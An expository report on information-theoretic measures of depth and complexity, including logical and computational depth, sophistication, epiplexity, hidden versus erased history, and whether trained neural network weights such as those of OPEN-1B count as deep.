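Depth also unified two older results about hard problems. If a computer could quickly solve NP-complete problems by consulting either a table with very few entries or a random table, a large hierarchy of problem classes would collapse, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. Antunes and colleagues observe that both kinds of table are shallow, even under a very short time limit for each entry. They prove that any decidable problem a computer can solve quickly with a shallow table also has small circuits, which is enough to derive the collapse. This resembles the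 theorem of Juedes and colleagues that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep.

### Recognizing a string without producing it

A Boolean formula combines variables that can each be true or false. Suppose a formula with 1,000 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment, a choice of values that makes the formula true. A very short program can recognize this assignment when given the formula, by inserting the values and checking the result. Producing the assignment may require searching up to 2^1000 possibilities, unless the program already contains many of the assignment's 1,000 bits.

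The distinguishing complexity of x, which Michael Sipser introduced in 1983, is the length of the shortest program that accepts x within a time limit and rejects every other string. Without a time limit, it equals ordinary Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant, because a program can produce x by trying all strings until the recognizer accepts one. Antunes and colleagues define distinguishing depth as the time-bounded complexity of producing x minus the time-bounded complexity of recognizing it. Both terms have a time limit, whereas basic computational depth subtracts the complexity of producing x without one.

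Nobody has proved that the two terms ever differ by much. Lance Fortnow and Martin Kummer showed that if the terms never differed by much, an efficient algorithm could tell formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment from formulas with none. That algorithm would also make it possible to factor large numbers efficiently, which much of today's cryptography assumes is impossible.

Shallow solutions are comparatively easy to find. Antunes and colleagues prove that if a large enough share of a formula's satisfying assignments have low distinguishing depth, a randomized algorithm finds one in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. If there are A satisfying assignments, a program of little more than log A bits can recognize a typical one. If that assignment is shallow, a program that produces it is nearly as short as the one that recognizes it. The algorithm therefore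 runs random programs of about that length. There are not many more such programs than satisfying assignments, so one of them soon prints a solution. Antunes and colleagues conjecture that a polynomial-time version exists.

### Which versions keep a slow growth law?

Distinguishing depth obeys a slow growth law that applies to every string and involves no probability. Let f be a function computable in polynomial time whose outputs are not drastically shorter than its inputs, and that maps at most m inputs to the same output. Then the depth of f(x) exceeds the depth of x by at most 2 log m + O(log n), with suitably adjusted time limits. If f is one-to-one, the increase is at most a constant.

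The proof compares the two terms. A program can produce f(x) by producing x and applying f, so f(x) is about as easy to produce as x. A program can recognize x by applying f to a candidate and checking whether the result is f(x), so x is about as easy to recognize as f(x). If several inputs have the same output, the recognizer also has to tell x from the others, which accounts for the 2 log m term.

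A similar argument gives such a law for basic computational depth, though Antunes and colleagues do not state one. Let f be a short, fast function that never maps two inputs to the same output. Producing f(x) within a slightly longer time limit takes at most a constant number of bits more than producing x. A slow program can recover x from f(x) by trying every input, so K(x) exceeds K(f(x)) by at most a constant. The depth of f(x) therefore exceeds that of x by at most a constant. If up to m inputs share an output, the slow program also needs about log m bits to choose among them, so the depth can rise by about that amount.

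This bound is weak for processes that discard a lot of information. An example is a procedure that turns half of all 1,000-toss sequences into the same hypothetical string. A typical toss sequence is shallow, but the procedure would have a one-half probability of turning it into this string, which would have a computational depth of about 1,000 bits. Under Bennett's law, an excess of 1,000 bits has a probability of roughly 2^−1000. Whether basic computational depth satisfies a law as strong as Bennett's therefore depends on whether such strings exist, which is the open problem described in the previous section.

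*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos, Souto and Vitányi, 2009) connects the different definitions through an older concept, randomness deficiency. The randomness deficiency of x under a probability distribution is the number of bits by which K(x) falls short of log(1/probability), the code length for x under that distribution. For n fair coin tosses, the code length is n, so the deficiency is n − K(x), and a large value is evidence against a fair coin. Under the distribution m^t, the code length is K^t(x), so the deficiency equals the computational depth. Depth therefore measures the evidence against the hypothesis that x came from a typical short, fast program. The test for strong depth in Bienvenu and Porter's proof has the same form, since log(P(x)/w(x)) is the deficiency of x under the weighting w.

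All these measures still contain K or allow very large amounts of time. *Feasible Depth* (2007), by David Doty and Philippe Moser, defines two versions that compare limited machines only with other limited machines. One uses finite-state machines, which have fixed memory, and the other uses polynomial-time computation. Roughly, an infinite sequence is deep if, for every machine of the chosen kind, a more powerful machine of the same kind describes or predicts the sequence substantially better. Doty and Moser prove that, in both versions, simple sequences and random sequences are shallow and a slow growth law holds.

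### Sophistication, and why a time limit ruins it

The measures so far quantify how much time or description an object needs. Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, measures how much of the description is structure rather than accidental detail. Its definition divides a description of x into a program p and data d, whose combined length exceeds K(x) by at most c bits. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such p. The program must halt on all data, because otherwise p could always be a small universal interpreter and d the shortest program for x.

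A string of zeros has low sophistication because its whole description is short. Coin tosses also have low sophistication, because p can be a simple "print the data" program. A highly sophisticated string needs a long p, and mathematicians have proved that such strings exist. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that no formal system can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a fixed bound, typically no more than a few thousand bits.

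Sophistication is logical depth on an extremely coarse scale. Suppose a nearly shortest program q outputs x within t steps. Let p be an interpreter that runs its data as a program for t steps and prints 0 if the program has not halted by then. This p always halts, and it contains only a fixed set of instructions and the number t. Given q as data, p outputs x, so the sophistication of x is at most about K(t), provided that c allows for these extra bits. Any t up to 10^30 can be written in about 100 bits, so an object that anyone could actually compute from a nearly shortest description has very low sophistication.

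*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* proves that applying the Busy Beaver function to a string's sophistication gives its logical depth, up to a logarithmic change, in bits, in the allowed margin. A string can therefore have high sophistication only if computing it takes longer than any physical process could last.

Finzi and colleagues show that trying to fix the definition with a time limit, by replacing K(x) with K^t(x), makes sophistication useless. The time limit t is the same for all strings, so the interpreter that stops after t steps works for every one of them, and no string has a sophistication above a constant.

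### Epiplexity: structure that a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity). They want to explain how networks such as the game-playing AlphaZero can contain megabytes of learned information even though their training program is short. Epiplexity applies to a random variable X, typically a whole dataset drawn from some source, rather than to an individual string.

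Take a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset and can also draw samples, both within the time limit T. A code based on these probabilities describes an outcome in log(1/P(X)) bits, so an outcome with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. Let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + expected value of log(1/P(X)),

which is the length of the program plus the expected length of the data when encoded with it. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the expected length of the encoded data. Epiplexity therefore counts the bits of structure that are worth learning within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy counts the bits that remain unpredictable.

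Suppose a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is tossed 10,000 times. A program that assumes a fair coin needs 10,000 bits to encode the results. A slightly longer program that contains the number 0.7 needs only about 8,813 bits on average, so its total length, counting both program and data, is shorter. The epiplexity is tiny because the only thing to learn is the bias, and nearly all the information is time-bounded entropy.

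Time-bounded entropy and K^t differ sharply for a cryptographic generator that turns a 256-bit seed into a million random-looking bits. Each output's K^t is little more than 256 bits, because a program can store the seed and run the generator. But the program P* has to assign its probabilities before the seed is drawn. Finzi and colleagues prove that for such generators, under polynomial time limits, the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the output, and the epiplexity is constant apart from a negligible term. Computational depth is also close to zero, but neither K nor K^t reflects the fact that the output looks random to anyone without the seed.

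This example also rules out a slow growth law for time-bounded entropy, because a short, fast, deterministic program increases it from about 256 bits to about a million. Finzi and colleagues think epiplexity can probably also rise by far more than the length of the program that generates the data, but they have not proved this. They do prove that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist, some datasets of n bits have an epiplexity of at least order log n. This bound is modest, since log n is only about 40 when n is a trillion.

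### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Because nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues use trained neural networks. The size of a network's stored weights would greatly overstate how much it has learned, so they instead estimate the length of a description of the training process.

Their simpler method starts from the loss on each token, the unit that a language model predicts, such as a character or part of a word. Suppose a sender and a receiver begin with the same untrained network. For each new token, the sender transmits log(1/P_i(Z_i)) bits, where P_i is the network after i steps and Z_i is the next token. Both then train their copies on that token. At the end, the receiver has the data and also the final network P_M. Subtracting the cost of the same data under the final network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

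sum over i of [log(1/P_i(Z_i)) − log(1/P_M(Z_i))].

The estimate is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits to 3 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is 2.5 million bits. The loss never falls on random data and falls almost at once on very simple data, so both give a small area.

The estimate is not a proven bound, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and relies on an identity for Kolmogorov complexity that fails once programs have a time limit. Finzi and colleagues therefore use a second method, which provides an actual code for a network. A student network trains on artificial tokens generated by a teacher network. Each training step adds a number of bits to the code roughly equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions,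 which is the expected number of extra bits from using one distribution to encode samples from another. The total is typically several times smaller than the area under the loss curve, but the two usually rank datasets in the same order. The second method takes 2 to 10 times as long as the first.

Published scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of the network and the amount of data, extend the simpler estimate to large datasets. In the limit of unlimited compute, Finzi and colleagues derive an epiplexity of

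β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β),

where D is the number of tokens in the dataset and β and D₀ are constants fitted to the loss. For a trillion tokens of text, their constants (β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion) give about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. For a trillion tokens from images of 32 by 32 pixels, they give about 5 billion bits. This agrees with the direct measurements on smaller datasets, where text had the highest epiplexity and more than 99% of the information in the images was random.

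### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to take the starting state of a 64-cell automaton and predict its state 48 steps later. They compared three rules, using networks of 1 to 9 layers and a test set of 100 million tokens for each rule.

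Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the networks quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, so both its epiplexity and its time-bounded entropy were low. Rule 30 produces chaotic patterns, on which the networks made no progress, so its entropy was maximal and it had almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, small structures move through a regular background and collide. The loss kept falling slowly during training, and rule 54 had by far the most epiplexity of the three, with intermediate entropy. These measurements don't depend on whether rule 54 is capable of any computation, which Finzi and colleagues describe as proven but Wolfram Science leaves open after a search through 100 million initial conditions.

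The outputs of all three rules are shallow relative to the starting state, because a short program can produce each one by applying its rule 48 times, which takes only 3,072 cell updates. So neither logical depth nor computational depth would distinguish them.

The formal definition of epiplexity would not distinguish them either. This short program predicts every final state with certainty and takes less time than a trained network needs to read the input. It would be P* for each rule, with an entropy of zero and an epiplexity of at most a few hundred bits or so. The rules differ in the experiment only because the search is limited to networks trained in a particular way. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this restriction as a source of error and expect such errors to leave most comparisons unchanged, but here it produces the entire result. The experiment measures how much a certain kind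 of network learns, which may be what matters for choosing training data, but it does not measure the minimum over all programs.

Another experiment shows what happens when a network can find the short program. Networks had to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps. Some predicted the final state directly, while others wrote out 16 states along the way, so each prediction covered only 4 steps. With little compute, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks learned more about the moving structures. Above a certain amount of compute, the networks that wrote out intermediate states suddenly gave the shorter total description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned to simulate the rule, which takes fewer bits to describe than a catalog of structures and collisions.

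### The same chess games in a different order

The second main experiment used games from the chess site Lichess. One version of the dataset listed each game's moves and then the final position of the pieces, while the other put the final position first. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of each version.

A network that sees the moves first can work out the final position by following the game, which is easier than seeing the position first and having to predict moves that lead there. The position-first order gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. At small compute budgets the difference disappeared, presumably because the networks had learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

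The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter versions of both networks on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The two did equally well on chess puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2,000. At sorting positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much, the network trained on examples that put the position first was significantly more accurate. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a richer internal representation of the board. A simpler possible explanation is that the classification task also puts the position first, and that network had already been trained with positions as input.

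This change of order hardly affects depth. Moving the position from the end of a record to the beginning is fast and reversible, so K^t and K change by at most a constant if the time limit is slightly longer. The formal sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy also barely changes, since a program can rearrange the text before evaluating it. The order affects the networks because they predict each token from the ones before it.

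Finzi and colleagues prove that the order in which parts of the data are predicted can matter for every efficient program that has to predict them separately. Let x be n random bits and let y = f(x), where f is a one-way function that maps each string to a different string of the same length. Predicting x and then y takes about n bits, because y follows from x. Predicting y first also takes n bits, but no efficient program can then recover x reliably, so the total is higher than in the first order by more than any constant times log n. With unlimited time, the two orders need the same number of bits up to a constant.

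Epiplexity measures how much reusable structure a limited learner would extract from a source of data, while depth measures how hard it is to produce one object from a short description. A source can have high measured epiplexity even if each output takes a fraction of a second to compute, as with rule 54. Conversely, a deep string can have a short description that no limited learner would find.

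### Depth as the number of inferences left to make

*Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (Qiu, Wang and Xu, 2026) returns to counting steps, this time for databases that store some statements and derive others from them by logical rules. A stored statement has derivation depth 0. The depth of any other statement is one more than the largest depth among its immediate premises. If C follows from the stored statements A and B, and D follows from C, then D has depth 2. Storing C as well reduces D's depth to 1.

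Like Bennett's relative depth, this measure depends on what is already given, but it counts layers of inference in a fixed proof system and does not require the starting description to be nearly incompressible. Qiu and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, most statements whose shortest derivation from m stored ones takes n steps have a conditional Kolmogorov complexity of order n log(m + n), because describing the derivation requires specifying which statements each step uses. Logical depth has no such link to complexity, since a program of a few hundred bits can run for longer than the age of the universe without needing any further information.

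## Does a deep object have a history that is hard to recover?

The definition of depth does not require a deep object to have a history that is hard to recover. Depth measures how much computation it takes to produce the object from a short description, while recovering the history means finding that description from the object. Either task can take a lot of computation even when the other takes little.

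A deep object can have a history that is easy to recover. Suppose a short program runs for a year and prints a deep string x, and someone saves the program and x in one file. The file is deep, because a short, fast program can extract x from it, and by the slow growth law such a program cannot get a deep string out of a shallow file. But the program that made x can be read directly from the file.

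The opposite case is a shallow object whose history is hard to recover. Suppose someone encrypts a message of a million zeros with a modern cipher and a random 256-bit key. The ciphertext looks like a million coin tosses. It is shallow because a program of a few thousand bits, containing the cipher, the key and the number one million, can produce it in a fraction of a second. Someone who has only the ciphertext would have to find the key, and for a good cipher nobody knows a method much better than trying all 2^256 keys.

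### Deep, cryptic, ambitious and wise

Bennett has separate words for these properties. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* defines four:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Every program that produces the object quickly contains a lot of redundancy | The output x of the year-long program |
| Cryptic | Computing a nearly shortest program for the object, from the object, takes a long time | The ciphertext of a million zeros |
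| Ambitious | A universal computer that receives the object as input computes for a long time and then halts | The program p |
| Wise | The object is deep, and many other interesting deep objects are shallow relative to it | A table of answers to an NP-complete problem |

An ambitious object determines a long computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out. A programmer could type p in a minute and never run it. Since p is nearly incompressible, it is also shallow. The table in the last row is wise because a computer can quickly convert any problem with easily checked solutions into an NP-complete problem, then look up the answer in the table.

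Crypticity is a kind of depth. An object is cryptic if every nearly shortest program for it is deep relative to the object. For the encrypted zeros, a program that quickly computes the key from the ciphertext must already contain most of the key. Those bits are redundant, because a slow search could find them from the ciphertext. The ciphertext is therefore cryptic at a significance of up to about 256 bits, if the cipher has no serious weakness.

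An object almost always contains the information needed to find its shortest program. Someone who has an n-bit string x and knows the length K(x) of its shortest program, which takes only about log n bits to write, can run all programs of that length in parallel until one prints x. The obstacle is time, because no computable function bounds how long the search may take.

The two directions are easy to confuse. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines the depth of a string as the running time of its shortest program, but it also informally describes a deep object as one whose redundancy takes extensive resources to exploit. The encrypted zeros fit the informal description, because they are almost entirely redundant and nobody without the key can exploit that redundancy. Yet they are shallow by the formal definition. Bennett's phrase "buried redundancy"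 can be misread in the same way.

Nobody has proved that any ciphertext of this kind is cryptic. The claim depends on one-way functions existing, and none exist if P = NP. P versus NP was still publicly unsettled in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described speculation about unpublished results.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that one-way functions exist exactly when the time-bounded complexity K^t, the length of a string's shortest fast description, is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, no efficient randomized algorithm computes K^t correctly for more than a 1 − 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings. The result holds for every polynomial time limit of at least (1 + ε)n steps. So if computers could quickly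 find K^t for practically every string, secure encryption with short keys would be impossible. The theorem is about strings chosen uniformly at random and does not identify any particular object as cryptic.

### Erased, hidden and readable facts

A history consists of many facts, and some may be easy to recover from an object when others are gone for good. Let w be the object as it is now and let h be a fact about its past, written as a string of bits. K(h given w) is the number of further bits that someone with w and unlimited time would need to produce h. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) also gives the standard version with a time limit, K^t(h given w), which is the number of bits needed by someone who has only t steps. The two numbers separate three conditions:

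- The fact is erased if K(h given w) is large. No amount of computation can recover it from w alone.
- It is present but hidden if K(h given w) is small and K^t(h given w) is large.
- It is readable if both are small.

A natural measure of hidden history is therefore the gap

K^t(h given w) − K(h given w).

This measure is the computational depth of the fact given the object. It counts how many more bits of help are needed to recover the fact from the object when time is limited than when it is unlimited. Applying computational depth in this way is this report's own proposal, not an established measure.

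An incompressible fact can be partly erased, partly hidden and partly readable. About K(h given w) of its bits are erased, the gap is the number of hidden bits, and the rest are readable.

As a small example, suppose a program starts from 2,256 coin tosses, which it splits into a string a of 1,000 bits, a seed k of 256 bits and a string c of 1,000 bits. It writes a into a file. Then it stretches k into a million random-looking bits with a cryptographic generator, adds them to the file and deletes c. Years later someone finds the file and the generator's code. If the time limit allows only a single run of the generator, the values are as follows, leaving out the fixed length of the programs themselves:

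| Past fact | K(h given w) | K^t(h given w) | Gap | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String a | 0 | 0 | 0 | Readable |
| Seed k | 0 | 256 | 256 | Hidden |
| String c | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Erased |

With unlimited time, a short program can recover the seed by trying all 2^256 seeds until the output matches the file. That time does not help recover c, because every possible c is consistent with the file.

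The entry of 256 assumes the generator has no weakness that speeds up the search. If so, someone with enough time to try 2^40 seeds, about a trillion, needs only 216 bits of the seed and can find the other 40 by searching. Each doubling of the time limit shrinks the gap by one bit. The file is shallow whatever the time limit, because a program containing a and k produces it quickly.

RSA-896 is a number whose history was hard to recover. It is the product of two primes of 135 digits each, and it was published as a factoring challenge. Multiplying the primes takes a computer far less than a second. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring the number with the AI model Claude on September 19, 2026. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.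 K(h given w) was always tiny, because the number determines its factors and a few lines of code that try every possible divisor would eventually print them.

The gap for one of these primes at a short time limit is smaller than its full 448 bits, because a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996 quickly recovers such a factor from half of its bits, about 224. RSA-896 also shows that an object does not have to be cryptic to have a hidden history. Roughly one 448-bit number in 310 is prime, so describing RSA-896 through its factors saves fewer than 20 bits compared with writing it out. The verbatim description, which anyone can find, is therefore close to the shortest.

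K^t refers to the best program that exists, whether or not anyone has found it, so a new algorithm lowers the best known upper bound on the gap without changing the gap itself. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes an example. The agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, while keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. People usually call a fact hidden when nobody knows a fast way to recover it.

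The measure also fails for short facts. The answer to a yes-or-no question has a conditional complexity of at most a small constant, because a program can contain the answer. The same is true of a long fact with a very short description, such as a starting state of all zeros. The gap is informative only for facts that take many more bits to specify than the fixed overhead of a program, or for the combined answers to a long list of questions.

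### Why time limits make the past harder than the future

Without a time limit, information is symmetric. For any two strings,

K(h) + K(w given h) = K(w) + K(h given w),

up to a logarithmic term. Suppose a simple process turns h into w and never turns two different inputs into the same output. Then w takes almost no information to describe given h, and h takes almost none given w. Such a process erases nothing.

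Longpré and Mocas showed in 1993 that this symmetry breaks down under time limits if one-way functions exist, as *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts. A short argument shows how this hides an object's history. Let h be n random bits and w = f(h), where f is a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output. Suppose K^t(h given w), with a polynomial time limit, were at most c log n bits. There are only about n^c programs that short, so a computer could run them all on w for t steps each, apply f to every result and keep the one that gives back w. That would invert f in polynomial time, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way. So for any constant c, the gap exceeds c log n for almost every h.

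The existence of one-way functions guarantees only that the gap grows faster than the logarithm of the length, which is much weaker than the 256 bits in the example. To get a gap close to the full length of the secret, we must also assume that the best possible attack is hardly faster than an exhaustive search.

### An amount of work without its particulars

Logical depth is a number of steps and doesn't specify what happened in them. Bennett imagines replacing every random accident in the Earth's history with the output of a deterministic pseudorandom generator. The living things in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, yet he expects them to be about as deep as real ones, since which accidents occurred makes almost no difference to depth.

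Mutual information is a better measure of how much evidence an object contains of particular accidents. It is the number of bits saved by describing two things together instead of separately. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal have the same genome, which includes the results of many evolutionary events that could have gone differently. Bennett puts the mutual information between parts of a higher organism at a hundred megabits or more. But mutual information can arise instantly, as it does between fragments of broken glass, so it is not evidence of a long computation.

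Thermodynamic depth, a different measure, counts what actually happened to an object, including how much energy dissipated. Bennett said that an igneous rock probably has a large thermodynamic depth, although its logical depth is small. Because thermodynamic depth depends on the rock's actual history, nobody can determine it from the rock unless the rock has preserved that history.

Depth also doesn't indicate where the computation took place, only that it took place somewhere in the object's past. A copy of a string is as deep as the original because it is the same string, and a row of a hundred copies is hardly deeper. Whoever made the copies may have done none of the computation. Likewise, a neural network's weights are exactly as deep on the computer of someone who downloaded them as on the developer's.

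Bennett thinks depth commonly spreads like this in nature. He suggests that a beer-can pull-tab probably makes the ground it lies on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. Even a single DNA molecule gives evidence of a long evolution. Adding zeros or random digits to a deep string leaves its depth about the same.

Noise reduces the strength of the evidence before it affects the amount of work. If each bit of a deep million-bit string with a very short description is flipped with a probability of 10%, specifying which bits flipped takes about 469,000 bits, so the noisy string is compressible by only about 531,000 bits. The highest significance at which it can be deep therefore falls from nearly a million bits to about 531,000. With a flip probability of 49%, it falls to about 290 bits, which would still be overwhelming evidence if the string is deep at that level. At 50%,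 the result is a fresh sequence of coin tosses, so no evidence remains.

### How a long history stops leaving evidence

One of Bennett's favorite examples is a reversible cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells. The next color of a cell depends on its previous color and on the present colors of its four nearest neighbors, two on each side. If exactly two of the four are black, the cell's next color is the opposite of its previous one. Otherwise the two are the same. With black as 1, white as 0 and ⊕ for exclusive-or, the rule is

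next = previous ⊕ flip,

where flip is 1 when exactly two neighbors are black. Applying exclusive-or with flip to both sides gives

previous = next ⊕ flip.

Anyone who has two successive rows can therefore run the automaton backward exactly as fast as forward.

Bennett considers a system that starts as a repeating pattern with one small defect. A complicated wake spreads out from the defect, and he argues that the depth of the state grows with time. Only a large enough piece of the wake contains the evidence needed to infer the whole history. While the wake is still at an early stage, the history is no harder to recover than it was to produce.

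The automaton's recurrence time grows exponentially with the number of cells. Bennett concludes that the typical state becomes shallow if the automaton runs for a comparable time, because specifying the exact number of steps takes about as many bits as copying the state.

But a reversible rule cannot erase information. If the automaton started from the simple pattern, a short program could run it backward until that pattern reappeared and count the steps. Counting them would take exponentially long unless there is a shortcut. By the measure above, the system's age is present but hidden, even though its current state no longer gives anyone a reason to believe it is old.

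Bennett (2009), in *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past, and the Birth and Death*, adds that two states of the mixed system from different times still contain evidence of the dynamics between them, although each one is shallow. They resemble the random string and its exclusive-or with a deep string, which are deep only as a pair. Inhabitants of such a world would have access to just one of the two states. (They would also, he notes, be dead.)

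Bennett uses the sun and the Earth to show why some systems far from equilibrium still don't accumulate depth. The sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but its hot, turbulent gas probably destroys the traces of particular events, such as the positions of old sunspots, fairly quickly. The Earth is solid enough to preserve details for geological periods, and sunlight keeps it out of equilibrium, so its depth can continue to grow. He leaves open whether Jupiter's Great Red Spot is more like the sun or the Earth. It may contain evidence of its past, or it may not differ systematically from the spot of a century ago.

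Depth can also decline on Earth. Bennett expects a bacterial culture to stay deep just after the bacteria die, but to become shallow once they decay into an equilibrium mixture of carbon dioxide, water and other simple substances.

Whether a lost detail is hidden or erased depends on how much of the world we count as the present object. When someone burns a book, the exact state of the smoke, ash and heat still determines the text in principle, but much of the heat soon escapes into space as radiation that nobody can catch. Bennett estimates that each square meter of the Earth's surface radiates about 10^30 bits of randomness into space per year, while the rock beneath it can record about 10^22. Most details, such as where the drops of an ordinary rain shower fell, are therefore erased from the Earth, though they may still be hidden in the state of the universe as a whole.

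The rock that remains probably doesn't contain a scrambled summary of everything either. Bennett reasons that if a known random permutation scrambles a long string, less than half of the output reveals almost nothing about any given part of the input shorter than half its length. If someone tears a book in two and burns one part, the chapters in the other are still readable. But if a computer first scrambles the whole text in this way and then loses slightly more than half of the result, the rest reveals practically nothing about any single chapter.

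## Are trained weights deep?

Whether a neural network's weights are deep depends on what the program that reproduces them is given as input. With no input, a program that reproduces a language model by training it has to contain the training text, which can be far longer than the weights. If the text is given, the program has to contain only the code, the settings and a seed. Reproducing a network that learned a game from its rules alone takes no training text. The answer differs between these cases, and nobody has proved depth in any of them.

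### The size of the weights and the size of the data

OPEN-1B is a small language model from the company Gensyn, which released its weights, training data and code. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues report in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that it has 1.61 billion weights of 16 bits each, which makes about 26 billion bits in total. It trained on 400 billion tokens, and its final loss on unseen text was 2.58 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. A compression program that uses the model's predictions can store similar text at about that rate, so the training text compresses to roughly 1.5 trillion bits. Including the model in the decompressor adds less than 2%.

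Even after compression, the text is therefore about 58 times as long as the weights. A better compressor would narrow the gap, but it would have to store each token in 0.064 bits to close it. The gap is wider for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At an assumed 2.5 bits per token, the compressed text takes up about 4 × 10^13 bits, some 300 times the 1.3 × 10^11 bits that the weights take up.

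The weights can be deep outright only if they have a description much shorter than a program that simply prints them. A training program that contains its own data is far longer than the print program, so it doesn't qualify. The training run therefore doesn't show whether the weights are deep outright or shallow, since they may have a short description that nobody has found.

The result of this comparison depends on the number of training tokens per weight. At 3.7 bits per token, a 16-bit weight takes as much space as 4.3 tokens, and OPEN-1B was trained on about 250 tokens per weight. The result could be reversed for a large network trained with many passes over a small dataset.

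### Depth relative to the data

If the training text is not counted, the training run has a short description, less than a billion bits by the earlier estimate for the code, settings and seed. For OPEN-1B, the description doesn't need to list the order of the training documents, because the seed, 42, determines it.

The fastest known alternative is to store the weights in compressed form and decode them. At about 11 bits per weight, which is typical for such models, this takes 18 billion bits. But anyone with the text could compute those bits by running the training program. Relative to the text, the stored copy therefore contains at least 17 billion redundant bits, so under Bennett's definition it does not count as an explanation at any significance level below 17 billion bits. This argument relies on OPEN-1B's training being exactly repeatable, which is not true of most models.

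Proving that the weights are deep relative to the text requires showing that every fast program that produces them is redundant, not only the stored copy. The training run gives an upper bound on their depth. It took 27.8 days on 48 processors, or about 4.5 × 10^21 arithmetic operations at the reported speeds.

The upper bound falls sharply if the computation starts with more information, such as a late checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint for every 100 steps of training, and the final steps took about 47 seconds each.

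| Available for free | Shortest known program for the weights | Its running time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Compressed weights and a decoder, about 18 billion bits | Very short |
| Training text | Code, settings and seed, less than 1 billion bits | 28 days on 48 processors |
| Training text and the last earlier checkpoint | Code and settings, less than 1 billion bits | At most 80 minutes on the same processors |

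A disk that holds both the training text and the weights resembles Bennett's example of two shallow strings that are deep as a pair. A program that copies the whole disk contains at least 17 billion bits that a training program could compute from the rest. So the disk is a candidate for outright depth even if the weights alone are not.

### A network that generated its own data

Finzi and colleagues motivate epiplexity with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It used no human games, and the rules and learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any human. If the run is repeatable, the weights have low Kolmogorov complexity, so by that measure the network appears to have learned almost nothing. The weights may still be logically deep, in that they contain the results of a long computation.

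Suppose an idealized, repeatable version of such a run has a program of 10 million bits, including the rules, the learning algorithm, the supporting software and the seed. Suppose also that the finished network has 25 million 16-bit weights, which an ordinary compressor reduces to 11 bits each. The compressed weights take up 275 million bits, of which at least 265 million are redundant because the 10-million-bit program can compute the weights. The program doesn't need to contain a long text, so these weights are a candidate for outright depth, at a significance of up to hundreds of millions of bits.

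Networks that learn from artificial data are in the same position. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a network on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. A few lines of code can generate the entire dataset, so the training run is a short program that needs no outside input.

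In all these cases the running time of the training program is only an upper bound on depth, because another short program might produce the same weights faster. Making the training program count to a trillion before printing the weights would increase its running time without making the weights any deeper. For the 10-million-bit program, the bound holds at significance levels of 10 million bits and above.

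The OPEN-1B run included such idle work. About 6 of the median 28 seconds per step went to calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that lets others check the weights, and some steps were repeated after restarts. Leaving out both would give exactly the same weights and lower the upper bound by about a fifth. Further savings would need a way to train the network with less computation, and nobody knows how large they could be.

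### When nobody can repeat the run exactly

These arguments assume that the program produces the same weights every time. Many training runs don't, even with a fixed seed, because a graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel units and can combine their results in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round the result of nearly every operation. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

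The differences start in the last digits but can grow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements showing that changing the batch size or the processors shifted the accuracy of a trained model with 7 billion weights by up to nine percentage points. The same instability affects training.

If rounding accidents influence a run, the code, data and seed alone no longer determine the weights. A program that repeats the run must also contain a record of the accidents, which could be very long. For the OPEN-1B run, recording one bit for every 170 billion operations would take as many bits as the weights.

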